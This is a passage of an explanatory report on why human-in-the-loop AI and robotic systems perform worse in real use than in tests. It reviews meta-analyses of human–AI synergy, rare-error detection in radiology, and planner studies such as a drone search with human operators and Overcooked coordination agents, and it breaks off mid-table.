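# Why human-in-the-loop systems do worse in real use than in tests, and which design principles carry over between applications

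## What it means to put a person in the loop, and how to tell whether it helps

A human-in-the-loop system needs a person's input or approval before it goes on. For example, some satellite navigation apps show the driver a faster route but keep to the old one until the driver taps "accept". The driver might not tap because they know that the faster road floods in heavy rain, or because they are busy with a roundabout.

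Engineers put a person in the loop in search robots, driverless taxis, programs that write software and tools that read medical scans. They do this because people know things that the machine has no data on, and someone whose approval is required can stop a mistake. Yet many of these systems do well in simulation or in the laboratory and worse once real people use them in real conditions. Explaining why requires clear definitions, because "human in the loop" covers several different jobs and "worse" depends on what is being compared.

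### In the loop and on the loop

Suppose the app switches to the faster route after ten seconds unless the driver taps "cancel". The screen looks almost the same, but the driver has a different role in the decision. This is a human-on-the-loop system, which acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. A system with a person in the loop produces no output until that person contributes, while a person on the loop can block, change or override output that the system produces by default. A person whose sign-off is required is in the loop, even if they give it routinely.

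The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in a particular decision, so both can apply to the same machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes (in the loop) but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it (on the loop). The same car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct, although a person may be able to set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the distinction to people who review a system's work from time to time, and who can change what the system does in the future but can't undo what it has already done.

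The confusion has a history. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three lines of work:

- Supervision of automation, in aviation and industry. The person watches a mostly automatic process and prevents harm. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, for example, reviewed how operators supervise partly autonomous undersea vehicles from a distance.
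- Authorisation of weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined an in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only with a human command, and an on-the-loop weapon as one whose operator can override it.
- Labelling of data in machine learning. A program picks out the examples it classifies with least certainty, and a person supplies the right answers for training. That person may never see the finished system at work.

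The phrase "human in the loop" can describe both a data labeller and a weapons officer, who have very little in common. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to it for roughly this reason in *Humanwashing*. Early engineering drawings showed a real loop, in which information flowed from sensors to the operator and instructions flowed back to the machine. A system that scores loan applications has no such return path. Calling its reviewer "in the loop" mostly makes people feel safer, and Wilson and colleagues coined their title by analogy with "greenwashing".

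The objection is fair against the phrase alone, but it has less force against the gate-and-switch test, which anyone can apply to a particular decision. But as Baum and Laux themselves point out, passing the test does not make the person useful, because the person also needs the information, ability and authority to act. Human Rights Watch gives an extreme case, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets. Its operator is on the loop on paper but, by one account, has half a second to override it.

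### What a person can contribute

A person can supply information that the machine lacks, such as whether a road is flooded, or preferences about what counts as a good result. People rarely state their preferences in full, and *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) treats their demonstrations, orders and physical corrections of a robot as evidence of what they want. A person can also approve a proposed action before it goes ahead, correct an action or its result, or take over the job from the machine.

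Approving or correcting an AI's output involves several steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) splits oversight into monitoring, assessing, deciding and intervening, with a radiologist as the example. The radiologist spots a false alarm in the AI's output, judges that it puts the patient at risk, decides to override it and rewrites the report. A failure at any of these steps lets the error through, and if the log records only the final click, reviewers can't tell from it which step failed.

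### Planners, and the people inside their models

Several of the systems discussed below contain a planner, an algorithm that chooses a sequence of actions, or assigns tasks, to reach a goal. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use the example of a robot navigating an office building. The robot's position is the state, and its moves between corridor junctions are the actions. The outcomes of these moves are uncertain because the robot sometimes overshoots or stays put. A fixed list of moves would soon fail, so the planner produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the robot might be in.

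A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical form of this problem. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for each action in each state. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

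An MDP assumes that the planner always knows the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption and adds observations, with a function O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The planner then works from a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it after each step:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

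The new probability of a state is proportional to how well that state explains the observation, multiplied by how likely the robot was to end up in that state.

In this scheme, asking for directions is an action like any other. It takes time and returns an observation. But Kaelbling and colleagues define planning as finding the best behaviour given "a complete and correct model" of the world, which includes people once the robot asks them for directions. The planner therefore needs a human model, which is a set of assumptions about what people know, when they answer and what they will do.

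*HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that steers a drone hunting for a moving target and can send questions to an operator who watches camera feeds. The planner earns 100 points for catching the target and loses 1 for each question. It models the operator's reliability with two numbers, the probability of answering at all and the accuracy of the answers. The planner is given both in advance, and they stay fixed during the mission. The model spreads mistakes evenly, so an operator who should report "east" is as likely to say "west" as "northeast". This is already more realistic than some earlier planners, which assumed the operator was always available and always right.

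A planner whose arithmetic is correct can still make a poor decision if it overestimates how often the operator is right. Suppose a drone's planner puts a 50% probability on the target being south of a lake. It asks the operator whether the target is there, and the operator says no. If the planner assumes the operator is right 90% of the time, it lowers the probability to 10% and sends the drone north. But if the operator is tired, watching three other screens, and right only 60% of the time, the probability should be 40%, and the drone has left a good part of the search area on weak evidence.

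Other planners make richer assumptions about people. Dragan describes several, starting with a perfect collaborator who shares the robot's goal and carries out the best joint plan. A more modest model assumes people do whatever is easiest now, such as grasping a mug comfortably even if they then have to twist an arm to put it on the shelf. A third, for traffic, assumes other drivers pursue their own goals and react to what the robot car does. *When not to help* (2025) treats the person's engagement as a hidden state, which the planner must infer from the person's decisions.

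*Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, notes that MDPs rely on precise models of people, which are hard to get in the real world. A model can misjudge how far ahead people plan, or omit something they care about, such as drivers' dislike of having a car in their blind spot (*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, 2019). Systems with no explicit mathematics also rely on models of people, but these are unwritten. For example, the designer of a program that asks permission before deleting a file assumes that somebody will read the question.

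### Three comparisons that people confuse

Developers often test a system with a simulated partner, a program that stands in for the person. Replacing that program with real people while keeping the task the same tests how well the program models them. Replacing it with a better program is not enough. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested a planning agent with two simulated operators, one of which matched the statistics of real people's replies more closely, and still concluded that only a matched test with real people could show how either simulator shifts the scores.

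Real people take part in both **laboratory and field** settings. In the laboratory, the designers fix the task, the participants and the conditions, while in the field people have other work to do and nobody has removed the awkward cases.

**Team against the better of person and machine alone.** This comparison keeps the setting the same and changes who does the work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, where the person with the system does better than the person alone, from synergy, where they do better than both the person alone and the system alone. A poor chess player with a strong chess program shows augmentation at almost every move, but would usually do better still by playing whatever the program suggests.

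Augmentation is a reasonable standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where full automation is an option, synergy is the standard that matters, because without it one would just use the person or the machine alone, whichever is better. Synergy is also harder to check, because it requires measuring how the machine performs alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, but only 171 came with that measurement. They also warn that the set-ups researchers choose to study may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

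The three comparisons can give different results, as an invented example of a parcel depot shows. A camera reads the address on each parcel and proposes a chute, and the parcel waits until a clerk confirms the proposal or picks another chute. The figures are the number of parcels out of 100 sent to the right place.

| Setting | Clerk alone | Machine alone | Clerk with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clerk, test parcels | not measured | 93 | 90 |
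| Real clerks, test parcels | 82 | 93 | 90 |
| Real clerks, working depot | 72 | 70 | 79 |

The team of clerk and camera scores 90 in the laboratory with either a simulated clerk or real people, so the simulated clerk was a good stand-in. In the working depot the team's score drops to 79, a serious loss. The combination is still well worth having there, because the better of the clerk or the camera alone scores 72. The test parcels had clean labels and were read in good light. Real parcels arrive wet and torn, which hurts the camera badly, while a clerk can at least turn the box over.

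Each figure is misleading on its own. A developer who went straight from simulation to the depot would see a fall of 11 and probably blame the simulated clerk, which was not at fault. A manager with only the laboratory results would remove the clerks, because the system scored 93 without them and 90 with them, and the depot's score would drop to 70. Both settings with real clerks show augmentation, but only the depot shows synergy.

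### Automation bias and situation awareness

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. For example, a depot clerk who has confirmed two hundred correct label readings in a row might confirm the next one too, even though the label plainly names another town. The bias can also lead a person to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

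Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator can lack it without trusting the machine too much. Someone who takes control of a vehicle halfway through a junction may distrust the automation and still not know where the cyclist went. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, in which the operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade as the machine does more, leaving the operator least ready when it matters most.

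A simulated partner has neither problem unless a programmer writes it in. It answers the two-hundredth question as carefully as the first.

### The cases

The general findings of controlled experiments come next, followed by six groups of cases. The groups differ in what the person contributes and in how far the system has moved from simulation towards ordinary use.

Planners tested first with simulated people and then with real ones come closest to a clean test of how well a system models people. A disaster-response planner reverses the usual roles, since it gives the instructions and people on foot decide whether to follow them. In teams of search robots, one supervisor oversees many machines and has too little attention to go around. Robotaxis request help from remote staff while carrying passengers on public roads. Coding agents, which write and run software, repeatedly request approval,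 often from a user who wants to do something else. AI that reads medical images works beside trained specialists in clinics and screening programmes, where a missed finding can harm a patient.

This report deliberately covers a range of applications. If a way of presenting information or dividing the work helps only with search robots, the benefit may be specific to them, so there is more reason to call it a design principle if it also helps a radiologist and a programmer.

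## What controlled experiments show, and how a workplace differs from them

In the invented parcel depot example, the clerk and the camera together did worse on the test parcels than the camera alone. Real experiments give the same result on average. In the laboratory, people with AI usually do better than people without it, but even there they usually do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

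### Putting different experiments on one scale

Experiments on people working with AI measure all sorts of things, such as the share of images classified correctly, the time taken to finish a job or the quality of a piece of writing. Hedges' g puts these on a common scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores:

g = J × (average with AI − average of the baseline) / s

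Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples (it is about 0.96 with 20 participants).

Suppose clerks alone send 82 parcels out of 100 to the right chute on average, clerks with the camera send 90, and the standard deviation is 10 in both groups. The difference is 0.8 standard deviations, so g is about 0.8. If the clerks varied more, with a standard deviation of 20, the same difference of eight parcels would give a g of 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative g means the combination did worse than the baseline.

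Hedges' g measures the size of a difference relative to how much people vary, so it doesn't show how much the difference matters. A g of 0.5 could mean slightly faster typing or fewer missed tumours.

### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how they did together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. There was no synergy on average, because the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

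People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who asked participants to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, little better than guessing. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Cabrera and colleagues then asked participants from the same pool to identify birds in photographs, with the same design and interface and an equally accurate AI. On this task the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81% and the two together 90%.

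In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging which of the AI's answers to reject. Someone who can't recognise fake reviews, for example, also can't tell when the AI is wrong about one. This hypothesis fits both tasks. If it is right, adding a human approver to a very accurate machine is likely to lower accuracy unless the approver has information that the machine lacks.

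Results also differed by the kind of task, with losses in choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and gains in creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and is not clearly different from zero. Approving, rejecting and taking over are all decisions, so the losses are more relevant to most human-in-the-loop systems.

Most of those experiments used simpler AI than today's. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. An agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 of the papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Across the 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better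 of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

That looks worse than the 2024 figure of −0.23, but the confidence intervals overlap, and leaving out eight outlying experiments brings the new one to −0.20. The pattern held even though the technology had changed and almost all the studies were different.

### Division of labour, explanations and the limits of an average

In most of the decision experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person and the AI each judged the whole case. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis planned for them to do different parts of the job, and the average gain in those three (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with both more augmentation and more synergy. One way to divide the work is to set rules for when the machine passes a case to a person.

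The findings on explanations have changed more. In 2024, whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. In 2026, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no corresponding gain over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason for the mixed results. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis were told the right answer after each case. When participants had both explanations and this feedback, the combination of human and AI tended to outperform either alone (g = 0.30), but with explanations and no feedback, it tended to do worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). Explanations may help only people who get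 the chance to learn when to believe them. However, the positive figure comes from 24 effect sizes, its interval includes zero, and none of the experiments varied feedback between participants to test its effect.

The same weakness affects the findings on division of labour. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. They tested each factor separately and did not correct for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in their tasks or participants. The synergy figure in the update rests on only the 54 experiments that measured the AI alone, and these may involve different kinds of work from the others.

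The results behind both averages also vary widely. In the update, more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than the luck of who took part. A manager with one system in one office therefore can't assume that it will score near −0.35.

### Rare errors

Experimenters usually make errors common because each participant judges few cases. Berger and colleagues found that participants typically judged about 30. If 1 case in 200 were faulty, roughly six in seven participants would never see a fault.

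But rarity changes what an alarm means. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity, so that it flags 90% of faulty cases, and 90% specificity, so that it clears 90% of sound ones. If p is the share of cases that are faulty, the share of alarms that are right is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

For 2,000 cases this gives:

| | Half the cases faulty | 1 in 200 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases | 1,000 | 10 |
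| Faulty cases flagged | 900 | 9 |
| Sound cases flagged | 100 | 199 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 4.3% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but its alarms are mostly false in the second because there are so many more sound cases. For half the alarms in that column to be right, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.5%. Someone who uses it in the laboratory learns to act on alarms, while someone who uses it at work learns, correctly, that nearly every alarm is false and may then dismiss some of the nine real ones.

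People are also worse at finding things with their own eyes when those things are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers missed during ordinary work.

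Besides the difference in rarity, the radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues reply that any other cause would have to make people miss more when they believed the patients were real, whereas motivation would be expected to make them miss less.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on laboratory experiments that varied only how rare targets were. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there" (g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts.

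Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Experiments that give it may therefore overstate the problem for workplaces where people seldom hear how a case turned out. Berger and colleagues found that feedback can teach people when to trust an AI, but if faults are rare enough, it could also teach them to stop looking.

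Researchers disagree somewhat about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute the misses mostly to drifting attention. If they are right, telling people to report anything doubtful won't help much, because people who miss a target won't have been looking properly.

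Errors in an AI's answers can also be rare in real use, and some experiments are especially unrealistic in this respect. In research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to let people check AI systems more capable than themselves, experimenters have often assigned the AI to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A participant who always agrees with the AI then scores only 50%. Real users know that the AI is usually right, so they are tempted to agree with it, and they are mostly correct when they do.

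Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the more realistic case by telling participants that the model was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 people discussed hard questions with a model that was right on 75% of them. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another study, people checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

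### Stakes, time and the choice of participants

A participant who misses a target in an experiment usually loses a few points, while a radiologist's miss can lead to a patient's death. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* gives limited support to the idea that higher stakes make people careful enough to cancel the effect of rarity. Unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones quickly and accurately, but how often a target appeared still influenced them more than its reward. Rarity also affected the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues, who had every reason to be careful because they believed the cases came from real patients.

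The typical experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis was a single session without practice, which gave participants little chance to learn where the system tends to fail. A worker who uses the same system for months can learn this if someone tells them how the cases turned out.

People who use AI for months may also lose skill at working without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. After AI assistance became routine, they found a growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. Critics say that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that only nineteen doctors took part and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. A loss of skill is plausible, but this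 study can't establish it, and an experiment that ends after 30 cases could not have detected it.

Many experiments recruit crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. In the 2026 update, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so a trial with crowdworkers may understate how much a system would help people who know the job.

Participants' knowledge can also make a method look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who talked to a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that cross-examining the model helped. But on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues think the gain came partly from a simpler strategy of answering the questions you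 know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so its benefit shrinks as models improve.

### Knowing that one is being tested

People behave differently when they know that somebody is watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Hospitals have measured it in hand washing, using sensors that keep counting after the observer leaves. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that sensors in a São Paulo intensive care unit recorded staff cleaning their hands at 70.6% of opportunities when a human observer was present and at 40.3% when there was none. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites studies in which the difference ranged from 7 to 34 percentage points.

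Checking a machine's output, like washing hands, is a dull precaution that usually seems to make no difference at the time, so people probably check less carefully in the third month of a job than in front of an experimenter.

The evidence on skilled judgement is mixed. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in the clinic and later reread them in a laboratory. They did better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

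Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found the opposite tendency when they had ten expert readers reread their own old cases under test conditions. The readers agreed with their earlier reports nearly as well as other experts agreed with themselves when they read one set twice. Where scores changed significantly, they were higher in the test. Part of that rise may come from the design, because the researchers aimed to include ten cancers that each reader had originally found and ten that the same reader had missed, so the original scores were bound to look poor.

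Soh and colleagues suggest that readers in two earlier studies did better in the clinic than in the test because they had extra help, such as computer-aided diagnosis and additional images. People can look worse in a test than they are at work if the test takes away tools they use every day.

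## Planners tested with simulated people and then with real ones

Real participants cost money and get tired, so it is easier to run thousands of trials with a simulated partner. The value of scores from simulated trials depends on whether real people do about as well with the same planner.

Two systems have been tested with both simulated and real people. HARPS, the planner that steers a drone and questions an operator, needs only short answers from the operator. In the cooking game Overcooked, a person and a program move around the same kitchen at the same time, so each depends on what the other does next.

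### A person as an extra sensor

In HARPS, a drone hunts a target that travels by car or on foot through a square kilometre of farmland, hills and houses. On the road the target averages 20 metres per second and the drone only 15, so the drone can't simply chase it. The drone's camera covers a narrow cone, and the drone must get within 75 metres of the target to capture it. A remote operator watches other cameras around the area and can outline a place on the map and name it, for example "Pond".

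Burks and colleagues built the planner around a loop:

1. The planner holds a belief, in the form of many weighted guesses about where the target is and whether it is driving or walking.
2. It simulates possible futures from those guesses and picks a move, with or without a question. It might fly north and ask whether the target is south of the lake.
3. The drone moves, and its camera reports nothing, a detection or a capture. The operator says yes or no or doesn't reply, and may also volunteer something, such as that the target is near the farm.
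4. The planner gives more weight to guesses that fit these reports and less to the rest.
5. If the operator has sketched a new place, the planner adds it to its vocabulary. It can now ask whether the target is near that place, or north, south, east or west of it.

The sketch can be rough. In one example, the software reduced an outline of 661 points to four corners. It then worked out how likely a person would be to describe each spot on the map as "near" the place or "north" of it, with gradual boundaries between the two.

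The update in step 4 multiplies the old belief by two probabilities:

new belief in s ∝ old belief in s × P(camera report | s) × P(answer | s, question)

This assumes that the camera's errors and the operator's errors are independent. But the operator can watch the drone's video too. If the operator reports what it shows, the planner counts the same evidence twice, and its confidence ends up too high.

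### What an answer is worth

Questions take up the operator's time, so the planner has to decide when to ask. The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the planner gets an answer before it acts:

VOI = Σₒ P(o) × maxₐ E[U | a, o] − maxₐ E[U | a]

Here o is a possible answer, a is an action and U measures how good the result is. The first term is the expected result if the planner hears the answer and then picks the best action, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the best expected result without asking. A question is worth asking if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking it.

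HARPS includes the penalty for asking questions in its search for a good plan, so it has no separate step for this calculation. The reward for a capture is 100 times that penalty, so a question is worth asking if it raises the probability of a capture by more than roughly one percentage point.

Suppose a robot has time to search only one of two rooms, and the target is in the front room with probability 0.6. Without help, the robot searches the front room and succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose it can also ask a person who is right 90% of the time. If the person says "front", the probability of the front room rises to 0.54 / 0.58, or 93%. If the person says "back", the probability of the back room rises from 40% to 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%. Either way, the robot should go where the person says, and it then succeeds 90% of the time. The answer therefore raises the probability of success by 0.9 −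 0.6 = 0.3.

If the person replies only 57% of the time, the robot succeeds with probability 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.6 = 0.77. Asking now raises the probability of success by 0.17. Unanswered questions reduce the benefit of asking, but apart from any drawback of asking itself, they leave the robot no worse off than if it hadn't asked.

Bad answers are more dangerous. Suppose the person still replies 57% of the time but is right only 55% of the time, while the planner continues to assume 90% accuracy. The robot follows every answer it gets and succeeds with probability 0.57 × 0.55 + 0.43 × 0.6 = 0.57, which is lower than the 0.6 it would have achieved without asking.

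A planner that used the true figure would search the front room whatever the person said, because the answer "back" would raise the back room's probability only to 45%, so asking would not help. In this example, answers are useful only if they are right more than 60% of the time.

Burks and colleagues looked for this kind of harm in simulation and did not find it. They varied the simulated operator's actual accuracy from 30% to 95%, and separately varied the accuracy that the planner assumed. The operator's actual accuracy affected the capture rate. The assumed accuracy made no clear difference, although the planner did slightly better when it underestimated the operator's accuracy than when it overestimated it. The drone never did significantly worse with the operator's input than without it.

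This is probably because the drone gets many chances. A wrong answer sends it the wrong way for a while, but when its camera finds nothing, it can ask again, whereas the robot with two rooms has to commit. There were also only 50 runs for each combination of real and assumed accuracy, so a moderate loss in one combination could have gone unnoticed. Overestimating a person's accuracy probably does the most damage when the planner can't reverse its decision.

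### From a simulated operator to 36 real ones

In the main simulation, the operator answered 90% of questions and was right 90% of the time. With these answers, the drone caught the target within ten minutes in 82% of 250 runs, compared with 63% without them.

Burks and colleagues then recruited 36 people, most of them new to drones. Each person did one search of up to 15 minutes in each of three modes.

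| What the operator does | Targets caught |
|---|---|
| No operator | 47.5% |
| Answers the drone's questions | 77.8% |
| Volunteers information | 88.9% |
| Does both | 97.2% |

All three modes did significantly better than the drone alone. Burks and colleagues report no test of the modes against each other, and the gap between answering and volunteering is only four captures. They also didn't test people steering the drone without the planner, so the study can't show synergy.

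The real operators answered only about 57% of the drone's questions, and some said it was hard to notice when one arrived. Even so, in the mode closest to the simulation, where people only answered questions, the drone caught the target 77.8% of the time. The simulated rate was 82%, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

The task also changed between the two tests, so their similar results are only weak evidence that the simulated operator was a good stand-in for real people. The real operators had five more minutes, fixed starting points instead of random ones and a more detailed simulated world. The second test was probably harder, since the drone alone managed 63% in the first and 47.5% in the second. Real people added 30 percentage points to the drone's result, and the simulated operator added 19. People did slightly worse overall than the simulation predicted, but they improved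 on the drone alone by a good deal more.

People's behaviour shows more clearly what the simulation missed. In simulation, captures peaked when the operator drew about one sketch a minute, because each sketch gives the planner more questions to consider, and too many questions make its plans worse. No best rate appeared with real people. Some searches succeeded in under two minutes with a single sketch and others with nine, though three of the four searches with the most sketches failed.

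The planner's human model also doesn't account for operators who use their own strategies. The drone tended to drift towards a town with many roads, and one person deliberately gave a false report to get it out of there. In the model this counts as an error, but it helped, because the drone could then act on a later, truthful report and catch the target. Another operator placed the target in the wrong area of the map, but close enough to bring the drone near, and the answers to its follow-up questions then led it to the target.

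Accuracy explained only about 11% of the variation in how quickly different people caught the target. The share of questions they answered showed no clear relation to speed. One search took 188 seconds with 31% of questions answered, and another took 168 seconds with 80% answered. This fits the two-room example, where not answering does less harm than answering wrongly.

The operators were real, but the drone, the target and the cameras were simulated in a game engine. The study therefore tests the human model but provides little evidence about the effects of wind, glare or a lost radio link.

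### Overcooked and agents that train with their own copies

A yes-or-no answer is fairly easy to simulate. It is much harder to simulate someone who shares a kitchen with you.

Carroll and colleagues turned the video game Overcooked into a test of cooperation in 2019. Two cooks carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it for shared points. The standard kitchens differ in how much the cooks depend on each other. In Cramped Room, either cook can do every job. In Counter Circuit, the cooks walk around a central counter. They can go clockwise or anticlockwise, or pass onions across the counter, and any of these works as long as both follow the same plan.

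The easiest training partner to obtain for an agent is a copy of itself. Let V(π, μ) be the expected score when an agent with policy π cooks with a partner whose policy is μ. Self-play trains the agent to maximize V(π, π). To measure cross-play, researchers train several agents separately and average V(πᵢ, πⱼ) over pairs of different agents. The score that ultimately matters is V(π, h), where h is a person's policy, for which nobody has a formula.

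An agent and its copy always share a plan. If one tends to walk clockwise, so does the other, and neither learns what to do with a partner who comes the opposite way. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *OvercookedV2* by training ten agents for each kitchen. The last column of the table shows cross-play results after they changed the training to start games from more varied situations.

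| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues think the drop in Overcooked comes more from unfamiliar situations than from incompatible habits, like those of drivers from countries that drive on different sides of the road. When human players left plates on several counters, agents from the original project stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The agents had all the skills they needed to carry on, but had never seen a kitchen in that state.

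In a toy game that illustrates the distinction, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob can tell which animal it is from whether the number is odd or even, so he and Alice don't need to agree on which button to use. Yet agents that had trained in pairs failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice used. A Bob that trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

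Gessler and colleagues applied the same idea to the kitchens by starting training games from situations collected in games between different agents. Each agent still trained only with its own copy, so different agents could not develop shared habits. Cross-play scores nevertheless rose sharply, which means unfamiliar situations had caused much of the earlier drop.

The clash of habits is harder to avoid in other tasks. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a task in which four agents have to reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations, and separately trained agents seldom pick the same one. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with unfamiliar partners.

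Self-play agents also do worse with people. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, trained an agent by self-play in a replica of Cramped Room. It delivered about 7.5 dishes a game with a copy of itself and substantially fewer with 23 real players, the same pattern Carroll and colleagues had found. Pairs of people improved steadily over 20 games, while people paired with the agent showed no significant change. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, which would hide any improvement in the person.

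Some of this drop occurs because people react more slowly than a program and many are new to the game, not because of habits or unfamiliar situations. An agent that scores lower with people than with a copy is therefore not necessarily a bad partner. Having the same group of people play with several agents is more informative.

### More varied training partners

One remedy is to train an agent with an imitation of people. Behaviour cloning trains a program on recordings of human play to predict what the person did next in each situation. But recordings are scarce, and the set that Carroll and colleagues published has only 15 for Counter Circuit. An imitation trained on them covers only some of the ways people play.

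Another remedy needs no human data. In fictitious co-play, developers train a population of agents separately and keep early versions of each to stand in for less skilled players. Maximum entropy population training also rewards the agents for behaving in varied ways.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, developed a third method, GAMMA, which can use either kind of data. They trained a generative model on recorded games to compress each partner's style into a list of 16 numbers, called z, and to play in the style that any such list describes. New values of z produce new partners, including blends of those in the recordings. The agent then learns the policy that does best on average with all of them:

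π* = argmax over π of E_z[V(π, μ_z)]

An adjusted version uses a small number of human games to fine-tune the model and to favour values of z that resemble human play.

Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games with agents trained in nine different ways. They played in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where the soup can be onion or tomato and a wrong ingredient spoils it. These are the average scores for five of the nine:

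| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 34 |
| Maximum entropy population | 76 | 64 |
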